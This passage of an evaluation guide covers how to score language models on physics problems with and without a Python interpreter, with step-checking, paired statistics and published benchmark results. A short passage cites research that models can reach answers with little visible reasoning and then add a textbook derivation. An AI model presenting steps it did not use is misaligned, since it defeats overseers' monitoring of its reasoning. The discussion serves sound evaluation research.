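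6. **Run each trial in a new session and a new container.** Save the full reply, the execution log, the token counts, the time taken and the reason the model stopped.
7. **Ask for a check.** After the first answer, send "Check your working and give your final answer" in every trial, and save the second answer separately.
8. **Mark the answers.** Compare the last line with the correct period and accept it if it is within 0.1%. Count a missing or cut-off answer as wrong, and report how many there were in each condition.
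9. **Keep every trial in its original group.** If a model runs code after the prompt has forbidden it, the trial still belongs to the use-forbidden condition, with a note of the call.

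## Comparing a model's written steps with a hand calculation

The pendulum test grades only the last line of each reply. The earlier lines show where the model's solution first differs from a hand calculation, done with pen and paper and perhaps a pocket calculator. Two solutions can reach the same number through different mistakes, or use the same physics and reach different numbers. A process score grades the steps rather than the final answer.

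### Setting the two side by side

The tester should finish the hand calculation before reading the model's, because it is easy to accept a number already on the page without checking it. It also helps to compare the two quantity by quantity rather than line by line, since a model may do in one line what a person does in three.

The 1.37 m pendulum released at 38 degrees has a true period of 2.4143 s. In the table below, the hand calculation uses the series with one correction term and keeps at least five significant figures. The model's column is an invented example that uses the same formula but rounds the intermediate results.

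| Quantity | Hand calculation | Model's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(L/g) | 0.37370 s | 0.374 s | +0.08% |
| T₀ = 2π√(L/g) | 2.34804 s | 2.350 s | +0.08% |
| θ₀²/16 | 0.027492 | 0.0275 | +0.03% |
| Period | 2.4126 s | 2.4146 s | +0.08% |

The model's answer is closer to the true period, although the person was more careful. Both solutions leave out the second correction, which makes the period 0.07% too short. The model also rounds √(L/g) up, which adds 0.08% and nearly cancels the first error.

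All four values differ, but most of the difference comes from rounding to 0.374. The model's later lines follow correctly from that number. The tester therefore has to check each line against both the hand calculation and the model's own earlier values. If a value disagrees only with the hand calculation, its error comes from an earlier line.

Rounding also limits how many digits of the final answer are meaningful. A value written as 0.374 could be off by 0.0005, or 0.13%, so the period could be off by about 0.003 s. This makes the last two digits of 2.4146 mostly noise. Units also need checking on every line. Metres divided by metres per second squared give seconds squared, so the square root is correctly in seconds.

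If the model uses a different formula from the hand calculation, fewer lines can be compared. For example, a solution that uses the elliptic integral shares only √(L/g) and the period with the hand calculation above. The first step is then to check whether both formulas suit the problem.

### Symbols first or numbers first

Two people using the same formula may still work in a different order, as in the two solutions to the crate problem in the first section. The solution that put in numbers early rounded the change in kinetic energy and gave 22.2 J, while the one that kept the symbols gave 22.24 J. The difference disappears in the final rounding, but it would matter if a later line subtracted another 20 J, because the error would grow from 0.2% to 1.8%.

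Dan and colleagues studied whether models derive a formula before substituting numbers. They had a language model assign each solution to one of six patterns, including symbolic derivation and step-by-step numeric substitution. DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model distilled from it (a smaller model trained on its outputs) used symbolic derivation more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model, mostly substituted numbers early whether or not it got the answer right.

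They conclude that working in symbols contributes to accuracy, but one of their own models doesn't fit this well. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters substituted numbers first in 73.6% of its correct solutions and 57.6% of its wrong ones. With three worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy averaged 63.9% across the three sets of problems, compared with 59.6% for the distilled Llama model, which is more than twice its size and preferred symbols. The labels are also rough, because the sorting prompt allowed only one pattern per solution and many solutions mix several. The worked examples may also have influenced whether the models started with numbers or symbols.

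A tester should record whether the model rearranges the equations before or after substituting numbers, but should not grade that choice. The order affects how many values can be compared with the hand calculation. A symbolic solution may contain only one or two numbers, while a numeric one has a value on every line, any of which could be wrong.

### A reference for every intermediate value

Solving thousands of problems by hand for each new test is impractical. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to produce the reference solutions and hand calculations to check the programs. The benchmark covers engineering, but much of it is textbook physics, such as fluid mechanics, vibrations, thermodynamics and electromagnetism. The 2026 version has 150 templates. Each is a Python program that picks sensible values, writes an exam-style problem, and computes the answer and every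 intermediate quantity. The test set has 2,250 problems, 15 from each template.

Three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed the templates. For every template, each expert solved one problem by hand before seeing the reference solution. Of the 504 hand results that could be compared numerically, 459 (91%) were within 1% of the reference.

That figure probably understates how well the experts and the sound templates agreed. Gull and colleagues had mixed 20 faulty templates into the review without identifying them, and in 15 of these a wrong constant, unit conversion or sign carried through to the answer. Three experts checked each template, so 45 hand checks were made against a deliberately wrong answer. The experts rejected all 20 faulty templates. They also found real faults in the 150 genuine templates, 22 of which were rejected by at least one expert in the first round.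 The researchers revised templates until all three experts approved every one.

### Three automatic checks

The first check compares the final answer with the reference. If y is the reference value and ŷ the model's, the answer passes when

|cŷ − y| ≤ max(0.002|y|, min(c·u(ŷ), 0.01|y|), u(y))

where u(x) is one unit in the last digit that x shows, and c is a factor for changing units, such as 1,000 or 60. In words, the answer may be off by 0.2%, or by one unit in the last digit of either number, except that the model's own last digit excuses an error of no more than 1%.

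For the pendulum above, an answer of 2.41 s passes because it is 0.0043 s away from the true period, and 0.2% of the period is 0.0048 s. An answer of 2.4 s is 0.0143 s away but also passes, because the check allows for rounding in the last digit, up to 1% of the period, or 0.024 s. The small-angle value of 2.348 s is 0.066 s away and fails. When a question prescribes the number of digits, an answer must match exactly those digits to pass, so if this question asked for five figures, both answers in the table would fail.

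Because of the factor c, the check ignores the unit beside the number. It therefore accepts a correct answer in kilonewtons when the reference is in newtons, but it also accepts an answer that is a thousand times too large. The check ignores signs as well. When Gull and colleagues tightened both rules and made several other corrections, no model's score changed by more than 0.008, so such mistakes seem to be rare.

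The second check measures how much of the reference solution appears in the reply. Its milestones are the values that the reference solution computes and the question does not give. Milestone coverage is

m(r) = |R(r)| / |M|

where M is the set of milestones for a problem and R(r) the set that reply r reaches. A reply reaches a milestone if it states the value, within 0.5% and in any unit on the list, anywhere in the text. When the software finds no match, a language model acting as judge rules the milestone reached, not needed or missing, and only "reached" earns credit. The judge decides between 11% and 24% of milestones, depending on the model under test.

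The third check recomputes the arithmetic in the reply. It evaluates the expression the model wrote on one side of an equals sign and flags the line if the stated result is not a correct rounding of that value. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 because the value to five decimals is 0.95263, but it would accept 0.9526.

The invented pendulum solution would pass the second and third checks, because each of its values is within 0.5% of the hand value and each line follows from the one above. Neither check would show that the solution was accurate partly by luck.

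### A viscosity problem, scored step by step

One problem in the benchmark asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas at 430 K and supplies the formula:

μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ √(MT) / (σ²Ω)

Here M is the molar mass (146.06 g/mol), σ is the molecular diameter (5.128 ångströms), and Ω is a correction for collisions between molecules (1.1895). The hand calculation gives 62,805.8 for MT and 250.61 for its square root, so the numerator is 6.690 × 10⁻⁴. The denominator is 26.296 × 1.1895, or 31.28. The viscosity is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s.

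Qwen3-235B-2507, an open model from Alibaba, answered 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s. Gull and colleagues score its reply like this:

| Milestone | Reference value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MT | 62,805.8 | Reached: the reply has 62.8058 |
| σ² | 26.2964 | Reached, by the judge |
| Denominator | 31.28 | Reached, by the judge |
| Numerator | 0.00066896 | Missing |
| Viscosity | 2.13862 × 10⁻⁵ | Missing |
| Energy parameter ε | 222.1 | Not needed |
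| Reduced temperature T* | 1.9361 | Not needed |

Coverage is 3/7, or 0.43, and the final answer scores zero. The third check flags one line, where the model divides 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and writes 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The correct result is 6.763 × 10¹³.

The hand calculation shows that the model used the wrong units. The constant in the formula is for grams and ångströms, but the model converted these to kilograms and metres. The resulting viscosity was absurdly large, and the model wrote down an exponent 18 powers of ten smaller, perhaps because it looked right for a gas. The digits were still wrong, because changing grams to kilograms inside the square root divides the numerator by √1,000, or about 31.6, which is not a power of ten and so can't be corrected by changing the exponent.

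The first wrong number in the reply is 62.8058, but the automatic check counts it as a milestone because it differs from the reference by a factor of exactly 1,000. The check instead flags an arithmetic error several lines later that resulted from the first mistake. A person comparing the two solutions would notice the mistake at the first product.

The example also shows why a correct solution doesn't need 100% coverage. The last two milestones in the table serve only to look up Ω, which the question already gives. A flawless hand calculation would leave them out and probably score 5/7.

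To sort wrong answers by cause, the experts asked six questions in a fixed order and stopped at the first "yes". They looked for an invented value or equation, a wrong set-up, a wrong formula, a unit error, a sign error and finally a calculation error. This order suits any comparison with a hand calculation because it classifies each wrong answer by its earliest error. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models, and 64% of their 411 verdicts were calculation errors. Only one verdict was a unit error. Calculation errors made up 88% of the verdicts on easy problems and 57% on advanced ones. Dan and colleagues found a much smaller share in the older DeepSeek models, but they used different problems and had a language model sort the errors.

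### Slips behind correct answers

Gull and colleagues ran eleven models on all 2,250 problems without tools. The table shows the results for five of the models. The last column is a rough estimate based on the two columns before it, and assumes that each calculation is flagged independently of the others.

| Model | Final-answer score | Milestone coverage | Correct answers with a flag | Calculations checked per reply | Estimated flags per calculation |
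|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.6% | 3.3 | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 0.922 | 14.3% | 5.3 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 0.892 | 7.5% | 3.3 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 0.892 | 23.2% | 10.2 | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 0.812 | 14.7% | 3.8 | 4.1% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, at the top of the table, have almost the same final-answer score, but 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct answers contain a flagged line, compared with 14.3% of Claude's. Across all eleven models, the share ranges from 0.6% to 23.2%. An expert examined 189 of the flags and confirmed that 171 were slips, usually too small to make the final answer wrong.

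The raw shares are unfair to models that show more of their work. Qwen has the highest share, but it writes out about three times as many calculations as DeepSeek or GPT-5.4 mini. By this estimate, it does slightly better per calculation than Claude Sonnet 5.

DeepSeek's low rate has at least two possible explanations. It may be very good at arithmetic, or it may do the arithmetic in its chain of thought, which the checks don't cover, and copy tidy results into the reply. Its median solution took 3,060 tokens, and its median chain of thought took 2,380. Qwen has no separate chain of thought, so all its working is in the reply.

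The checks also miss many flawed steps. In a separate study, experts marked every step of 300 replies from five other models. Together, the arithmetic check and a judge that reviewed the remaining steps found only 36% of the 178 flawed steps behind correct answers. Of those 178 steps, 175 were calculation slips.

### What changed when the models could run Python

In a further experiment, Gull and colleagues offered the models a Python interpreter on 450 of the problems, three from each template. The models could call it up to eight times and use NumPy, SciPy and SymPy. This report calls that a tools-offered condition. Gull and colleagues compared each model's replies with its replies to the same problems without tools.

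| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | 66% | 18% |
| Final-answer score, without → with Python | 0.982 → 0.992 | 0.862 → 0.859 |
| Change in score (95% interval) | +0.010 (0.000 to 0.023) | −0.003 (−0.040 to 0.036) |
| Change in milestone coverage | +0.002 | +0.010 |
| Correct answers with a flag, without → with Python | 13.6% → 12.8% | 12.5% → 9.4% |

Neither model's score or coverage changed by as much as 0.05. A small change was almost certain for Claude Sonnet 5, because it could have gained at most 0.018. GPT-5.4 mini had far more room to improve, and most of its wrong answers in the experts' sample were calculation errors, which an interpreter should prevent. But it ran code on fewer than one in five problems.

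Those runs used GPT-5.4 mini's default setting, without a chain of thought. When the researchers turned reasoning on and left the interpreter off, the model's score on the same 450 problems rose from 0.862 to 0.964, and the share of correct answers with a flag fell to 6.7%. Writing out a longer calculation fixed errors that access to an interpreter did not. Because the interpreter went mostly unused, the experiment measures the value of offering Python to these two models, and requiring them to use it might have given a different result. The experiment also left out gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the eleven models, because no suitable provider handled its tool calls reliably.

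GPT-5.4 mini's flags fell from 12.5% to 9.4%, a difference of about a dozen replies out of nearly 400 correct ones, which could easily be chance. Claude's flags hardly changed even though it ran code on two thirds of the problems. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for a written solution with the values substituted into each formula, so a model could get its answer from Python and still make slips when it wrote out the steps.

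Process scores with and without tools are hard to compare directly. If a program computes five intermediate values and prints only the last, the reply may never state the other four, so coverage drops even though nothing went wrong. Coverage could also drop because the model reasoned less when it had a tool, an effect known as tool-induced myopia. To tell these causes apart, the tester can rerun the logged program with each intermediate value printed and count those values as part of the solution.

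### What the written steps can hide

A valid shortcut lowers coverage. One problem gives the velocity of a fluid as u = −xy and v = x² − 2y² and asks for its vorticity, or local rotation, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The reference solution evaluates two derivatives at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts them to get 3.9. One model subtracted the derivatives symbolically, found that the vorticity is 3x everywhere, and only then substituted x = 1.3. Its solution is correct and arguably neater, but it reached only one of three milestones. It lost two thirds of the process score because it kept symbols until the end, a habit that Dan and colleagues associate with good reasoning.

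A small difference in coverage is therefore weak evidence that one model reasons better than another. Claude Sonnet 5 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 0.922 to 0.899, but both score about 0.98 excluding the milestones that the judge marks "not needed".

The opposite failure is to state the wrong rule but use the right numbers. The hydraulic radius of a channel is its cross-sectional area A divided by its wetted perimeter P. Gull and colleagues took a correct solution and changed this step to read R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m. The formula is inverted, but the calculation still divides the area by the perimeter, so every value matches and the arithmetic is correct. They planted 60 misstatements of this kind in correct solutions, and the deterministic checks caught none. Four language models acting as judges did better, but the best, Grok 4.6, caught only 22.

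A person who writes out units has a good chance of catching this mistake, because a perimeter divided by an area gives "per metre", but the line gives the answer in metres. Other misstated rules have consistent units, so only a reader who knows the physics will notice them.

A model may write a solution with no visible fault and still have found its answer another way, as with the sum of 36 and 59. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower question of whether the written steps support the answer. They trained small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems in which a program can verify every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of those invalid solutions had no faults in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, such as adding the number of manatees where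 the problem calls for the number of salivary glands, when both happen to be 21.

In a second test, the researchers trained models on steps taken from other problems. These models still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, mostly short ones, but never wrote a valid solution. This shows that a model can give a right answer after writing steps that do not lead to it. The percentages do not apply to large models solving physics problems, because the tested models had only 124 million parameters and the researchers did not measure how the models reached their answers.

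Larger models may also rely less on written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without a written chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and after some changes in architecture. Such a model could find a pendulum's period with little visible working and then add a textbook derivation. A hand calculation can confirm that the derivation is sound, but not that the model used it.

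## Analysing the paired results

After marking, the tester has two results for each problem, one from the no-tools condition and one from the tools-offered condition. Comparing these results problem by problem gives a more precise answer than comparing the two overall percentages, which is simpler but ignores that both percentages come from the same problems.

The data set used throughout this section is invented. A model attempts 200 physics problems once in each condition:

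| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong without tools | 34 | 46 | 80 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The model scores 60% without tools and 71% with them, a gain of 11 percentage points. This gain comes entirely from the discordant problems, which the model got right in only one condition. There are 34 gains and 12 losses, so 46 in all. (By coincidence, 46 is also the number it got wrong both times.)

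### Testing the difference

If the interpreter made no difference, a discordant problem would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b gains and c losses, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 12)² / 46 = 10.5

If gains and losses were equally likely, a value at least this large would occur in only about one in 800 experiments (p = 0.0012), so chance is a poor explanation for the gain.

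Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. This continuity correction lowers the statistic here to 9.6. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it. They calculated each version's false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and between 10 and 100 pairs, against a target of 5%. The rate never exceeded 5.4% without the correction or 3.6% with it, so the corrected test misses more real differences. They also recommend the mid-p test, an exact calculation that counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it gives p = 0.0011 for the invented data.

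McNemar's test doesn't give the size of the gain, so the tester also needs an interval. The standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary from one set of problems to another, is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(46 − 2.42) / 200 = 0.033

or 3.3 points. The 95% interval is 11 ± 1.96 × 3.3, which runs from about 4.5 to 17.5 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and it suits two conditions equally well. An unpaired analysis treats the two scores as if they came from different problems:

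SE = √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.71 × 0.29/200) = 0.047

That is 4.7 points, and the interval widens to 1.7 to 20.3. Pairing helps because a problem that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. An unpaired test would need about twice as many problems to be as precise. Pairing requires no extra runs if the tester has saved the result for each problem.

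### Why the losses matter

The same two scores, 60% and 71%, could come from very different numbers of gains and losses:

| Gains | Losses | McNemar's statistic | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 22.0 | 6.7 to 15.3 points |
| 34 | 12 | 10.5 | 4.5 to 17.5 points |
| 60 | 38 | 4.9 | 1.4 to 20.6 points |

More losses make the gain less certain, but they also matter in themselves. In the last row, the model fails with tools on 38 of the 120 problems it solved without them, almost a third. A physicist who works mostly on such problems would do better without code execution. In the main example, the share is 10%. If all the gains and losses there were real, a model that always picked the better method would solve 154 problems, or 77%. Losses also occur in real tests. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), five models each lost between 10 and 32 of 200 questions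 when they gained access to a chemistry simulator.

Some losses, however, are due to chance. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time with or without tools, it will be right without them and wrong with them in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of paired trials. Seventy-five such problems would produce an average of 12 losses and 12 gains, even if the interpreter had no effect.

To find the real losses, the tester can run the 12 lost problems another ten times in each condition. Only the new runs should count, because the tester picked these problems knowing that the model had solved them without tools and failed with them. If the model now solves a problem nine times without tools and three times with them, the loss is probably real. If it solves the problem eight times in each condition, the original loss was probably chance. The tester can then check the logs of the real losses for a cause, such as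 a wrong argument in a program.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten runs per question. Single runs at temperature zero gave different results for 329 questions, but 25% of these showed no reliable change over the ten runs. Single runs also missed 42% of the questions that Cacioli classed as reliably changed. The share of the 329 differences that were due to chance is probably higher than 25%, because Cacioli counted a difference of as few as two right answers in ten as reliable. If both versions solved a question half the time, a difference at least that large would appear in about half of all comparisons.

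Repeated runs also make the estimate of the overall gain more precise. The tester averages each problem's runs within each condition, subtracts one average from the other, and calculates the standard error from the 200 differences. With three runs per problem, the sample size is still 200, because repeated answers to the same problem are not independent.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise caused by a model answering the same question differently each time from noise caused by the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of models, the noise from varying answers was usually larger, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

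Lowering the temperature to zero is not a good substitute for averaging. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. For example, a model that solves a problem 60% of the time could appear to solve it every time.

### Offering a tool and using it

The 11-point gain is the effect of offering an interpreter. It averages over all 200 problems, including those on which the model ran no code. Suppose the log shows that the model ran code on 140 problems, a call rate of 70%. The overall gain is then

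11 = 0.7 × (gain where code ran) + 0.3 × (gain where no code ran)

If offering code execution affects answers only when the model runs code, the second gain is zero and the first is 11/0.7, or about 16 points on the problems where the model ran code. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.7 gives a range of about 6 to 25 points. The estimate applies only to the kinds of problem on which this model chose to run code, so it doesn't predict the gain from making the model run code on the other 60.

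The assumption fails if the mere presence of a tool changes the model's plan. With an interpreter available, a model might use the elliptic integral for a pendulum instead of the small-angle formula. If it then evaluates the integral in text, the tool's availability has corrected the answer, but the log contains no call. Suppose such effects raise the score by 10 points on the problems without calls. These effects then account for 3 of the 11 points, which leaves a gain of 8/0.7, or about 11 points, on the problems where code ran.

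The presence of a tool can also do harm. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested models on grade-school maths problems, most of them with distracting details added. They separated the effect of the tool-calling format from the effect of the tool:

| Set-up | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-calling format, no tool connected | 78.6% | 86.8% |
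| Calculator that returns a placeholder | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 75.8% | 76.6% |

With a working calculator, Qwen3-32B scored 15.6 points lower than with ordinary reasoning. But the format alone had already lowered its score by 12.8 points, before any tool was connected. Dividing the 15.6-point loss by the call rate would therefore wrongly attribute all of it to the calculator. The placeholder results are harder to interpret, because a tool that returns useless output may reduce a model's accuracy more than having no tool. The models are also fairly old, and such large losses on easy problems suggest that the harness caused part of the drop.

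The score with an irrelevant tool is a better baseline when dividing the gain by the share of problems on which the model ran code. If the hypothetical model scored 58% with the irrelevant tool, the gain would be 13 points overall, or about 19 points on the problems where it ran code. These figures assume that the two tool descriptions affect the model's plan in the same way.

### Why problems with and without calls differ

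It is tempting to skip the no-tools condition and compare the problems on which the model ran code with those on which it did not. The invented data show why this is misleading:

| | Problems | Right without tools | Right with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ran code | 140 | 67 (48%) | 89 (64%) |
| Model ran no code | 60 | 53 (88%) | 53 (88%) |
| All | 200 | 120 (60%) | 142 (71%) |

In the tools-offered condition, the model ran code mostly on harder problems, which makes code appear to lower accuracy. The model got 64% right when it ran code and 88% right when it didn't. However, on the problems where it ran code, it had scored only 48% without tools, so its score on them rose by 16 points.

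The bias can also make code look more useful than it is. This would happen with Qwen3-8B, which in the tests described earlier often called Python on problems it could already solve and skipped it on ones it usually failed.

Comparing the same 140 problems across conditions removes most of this bias, but some can remain. If a model starts each problem in text and runs code only when it gets stuck, the attempts without code are the ones that happened to go well. For a problem the model solves in text half the time, the attempts without a call could all be right, against 50% in the no-tools condition, even though having the tool available didn't help them. The attempts with a call are the ones that were going badly, so comparing them with the same 50% would understate how much the code helped. Dividing the overall gain by the call rate avoids this problem because it doesn't analyse the two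 groups separately.

### Variants from one template

The calculations above treat the 200 problems as independent. They probably aren't independent if they consist of 40 templates with five sets of numbers each. A model that gives SciPy the wrong argument for one pendulum problem is likely to do the same for the other four from that template, so one mistake would be counted as five losses.

Miller gives a standard error that allows for such clusters. In the paired case it can be written as

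SE = (1/n) √( Σ over templates of (Σ over variants of (d − d̄))² )

where d is 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the average of d over all problems. When variants of a template change in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring, and the standard error grows. If a template is hard in both conditions, its d values are all 0, so shared difficulty alone does little harm. What matters is whether the interpreter has a similar effect on all the variants.

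If each template has m variants, clustering multiplies the standard error by roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the d values of variants from the same template. With five variants and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.48, so the standard error in the example rises from 3.3 to 4.9 points and the interval becomes 1.4 to 20.6. If all five variants always changed together, the interval would run from −3.5 to 25.5 and include zero. In real data on single models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and 3 times as large on another.

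Another method is to resample whole templates. The tester draws 40 templates at random, allowing repeats, keeps all five variants of each, and recalculates the gain. The tester repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gull and colleagues used this method for their engineering benchmark.

The choice of cluster determines how far the result generalises. Tong and colleagues resampled individual problems and got an interval of 29.2 to 33.7 points for the advantage of executed over simulated code. That interval applies to new problems from the same 40 tasks. An interval for new kinds of task would probably be much wider, because the gap varied so much between tasks.

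### Making several comparisons

Six conditions can be compared in 15 pairs. If none of them truly differed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one pair gave p < 0.05. Testing each type of problem separately raises that chance further.

Holm's method corrects for running several tests. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For example, with four p-values of 0.0012, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass, but the third fails even though it is below 0.05. When Gull and colleagues compared eleven models in this way, 36 of the 55 pairs differed significantly.

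Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect, so it helps to make few of them. The tester should name the main comparison before running any trials and present the others as exploratory. The main comparison is usually between trials where the model is offered tools and trials where it is not.

### How many problems the test needs

The number of problems depends on the smallest gain worth detecting and on how often the two conditions disagree. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, Miller's formula is

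n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance between problems in the true effect of the tools, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances in the two conditions, and K is the number of runs per problem in each condition. With one run, the bracketed term is approximately the share of discordant problems. If 20% are discordant, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 7.85 × 0.20/0.05², or about 625 problems. Detecting a gain of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

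Running each problem more than once reduces the number of problems needed but usually increases the number of trials. Suppose 0.12 of the 0.20 comes from run-to-run variation. Three runs per problem cut that part to 0.04, so the test needs about 377 problems instead of 625, but it takes 1,131 trials per condition. This is worthwhile if good problems are harder to obtain than computing time. Extra variants of a template are a poor substitute for new problems. With five variants per template and a correlation of 0.3 within templates, the single-run test would need about 1,375 problems.

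By the same formula, a test of 200 problems with the invented data's 23% discordant share can detect a gain as small as about 9.5 points. The pendulum test has only 60 problems. With the same discordant share and one run each, it could detect a gain of about 17 points overall, and about 30 points within a band of 20 problems.

The usual intervals also become unreliable in sets this small. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Paired intervals also contained the true value too rarely on small sets, and the researchers recommend Bayesian intervals instead. The flaw is most obvious when no problems are discordant. If a model solves all 20 small-angle pendulums in both conditions, the paired formula gives a standard error of zero,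 as if the tools could never change an answer. But even if the true discordant rate were 14%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no discordant problems in a set of 20.

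## How much code execution changes scores on physics problems

In published tests, letting models run code has changed their scores on physics problems by between almost nothing and about 45 percentage points. The changes were smallest on the textbook engineering problems of Gull and colleagues, where offering Python changed two models' scores by a point or less, and largest in a test where models could run a chemistry simulator. Scores rose by up to 15 points on Olympiad problems and about 5 points on research problems.

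These tests used different models, tools and marking rules, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Still, across them, running code seems to help most when a model can set up a problem correctly but can't finish the calculation in text.

### Olympiad problems

Physics olympiads are competitions for secondary-school students, and their problems often need long derivations. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 11,586 problems of this standard from Chinese training materials. Two thirds of the answers are symbolic expressions, and one in eight is a number. Without tools, the best of 18 models, Grok-4.2, answered 33.7% correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.1% and GPT-4o 10.4%. Trained students scored 48.5%, but that figure uses the best result from two or three students on each problem, and some students had a scientific calculator.

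For a test with tools, the researchers picked 400 of the problems and gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o a Python interpreter with SymPy, NumPy and SciPy. The models could call the interpreter up to three times per problem and had no network access. The prompts and decoding settings were the same as in the runs without tools. Each model attempted every problem in Chinese and in English, and language models from other developers graded the results.

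| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | 44% | 98% |
| Gain in answer score | 3.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Gain in process score | 1.0 point | 9.3 points |

GPT-4o gained less partly because it ran code less often. Dividing each model's gain by its call rate, as in the previous section, gives about 8 points for GPT-4o on the problems where it ran code and about 15 for Claude. By this estimate, GPT-4o would still have gained about half as much as Claude if it had run code equally often.

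Xu and colleagues give no intervals for these gains, but the paired formula from the previous section gives rough ones. If Claude was right in only one of the two conditions on 40% of the problems, the 95% interval for its gain would run from 9 to 21 points. If the same was true of GPT-4o on 15% of the problems, its interval would run from −0.3 to 7.3 points. Chance could therefore explain GPT-4o's gain, but almost certainly not Claude's.

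The size of Claude's gain also depends on the choice of problems. The 400 included a larger share of numerical and equation answers than the full set, and Python is probably most useful on these. The researchers don't report the gain for each type of answer, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose half of the 400 had numerical answers, and Python added 25 points on those and 5 on the rest. The average gain would be 15 points. On the full set, with one numerical answer in eight, it would be 7.5.

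Some of the gain may come from extra turns rather than from Python, since a model that made three separate calls had four turns instead of one. In *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), allowing more turns helped some models even though the tools stayed the same. The study tested seven models in 105 simulated mechanics scenes, where a model has to push objects and take measurements before it can answer. When the maximum number of rounds was raised from 5 to 20, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% and Kimi K2.5's from 27.4% to 56.2%. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 40%.

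Extra turns probably matter less on olympiad problems than in PhysMent, where a model must use a round to measure anything and fails the scene if it runs out of rounds. But the models differ so much that there is no standard amount to subtract from Claude's 15 points to account for extra turns.

Claude's process score rose by 9.3 points out of 100, which suggests that it improved more than the last line of its solutions. The judges split each solution into steps and gave each step 0, 0.5 or 1. If each solution had five steps and Python had only corrected the final number in 15% of the solutions, the process score would have risen by 3 points. Claude may also have used Python for intermediate steps, or the extra turns may have let it redo more of the derivation.

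### Research problems

CritPt is a test of research-level physics. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more than 50 physicists created its 71 previously unpublished challenges, modelling them on entry-level research projects. The challenges break down into about 190 smaller tasks called checkpoints. Every answer takes a form that a program can mark, such as a formula or a Python function.

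One challenge is a public example. The benchmark's creators tested GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, on the other 70 and ran each of them five times:

| | No tools | Code | Code and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on challenges | 5.7% | 10.6% | 12.6% |
| Challenges solved in at least four of five runs | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Average score on checkpoints | 15.3% | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| The same, with correct answers to earlier checkpoints supplied | 20.0% | 23.9% | 24.5% |

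Code execution nearly doubled GPT-5's score on the challenges, but the gain was 17 more correct answers in 350 runs, and a few challenges could account for all of them. If four challenges went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right and the rest did not change, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points.

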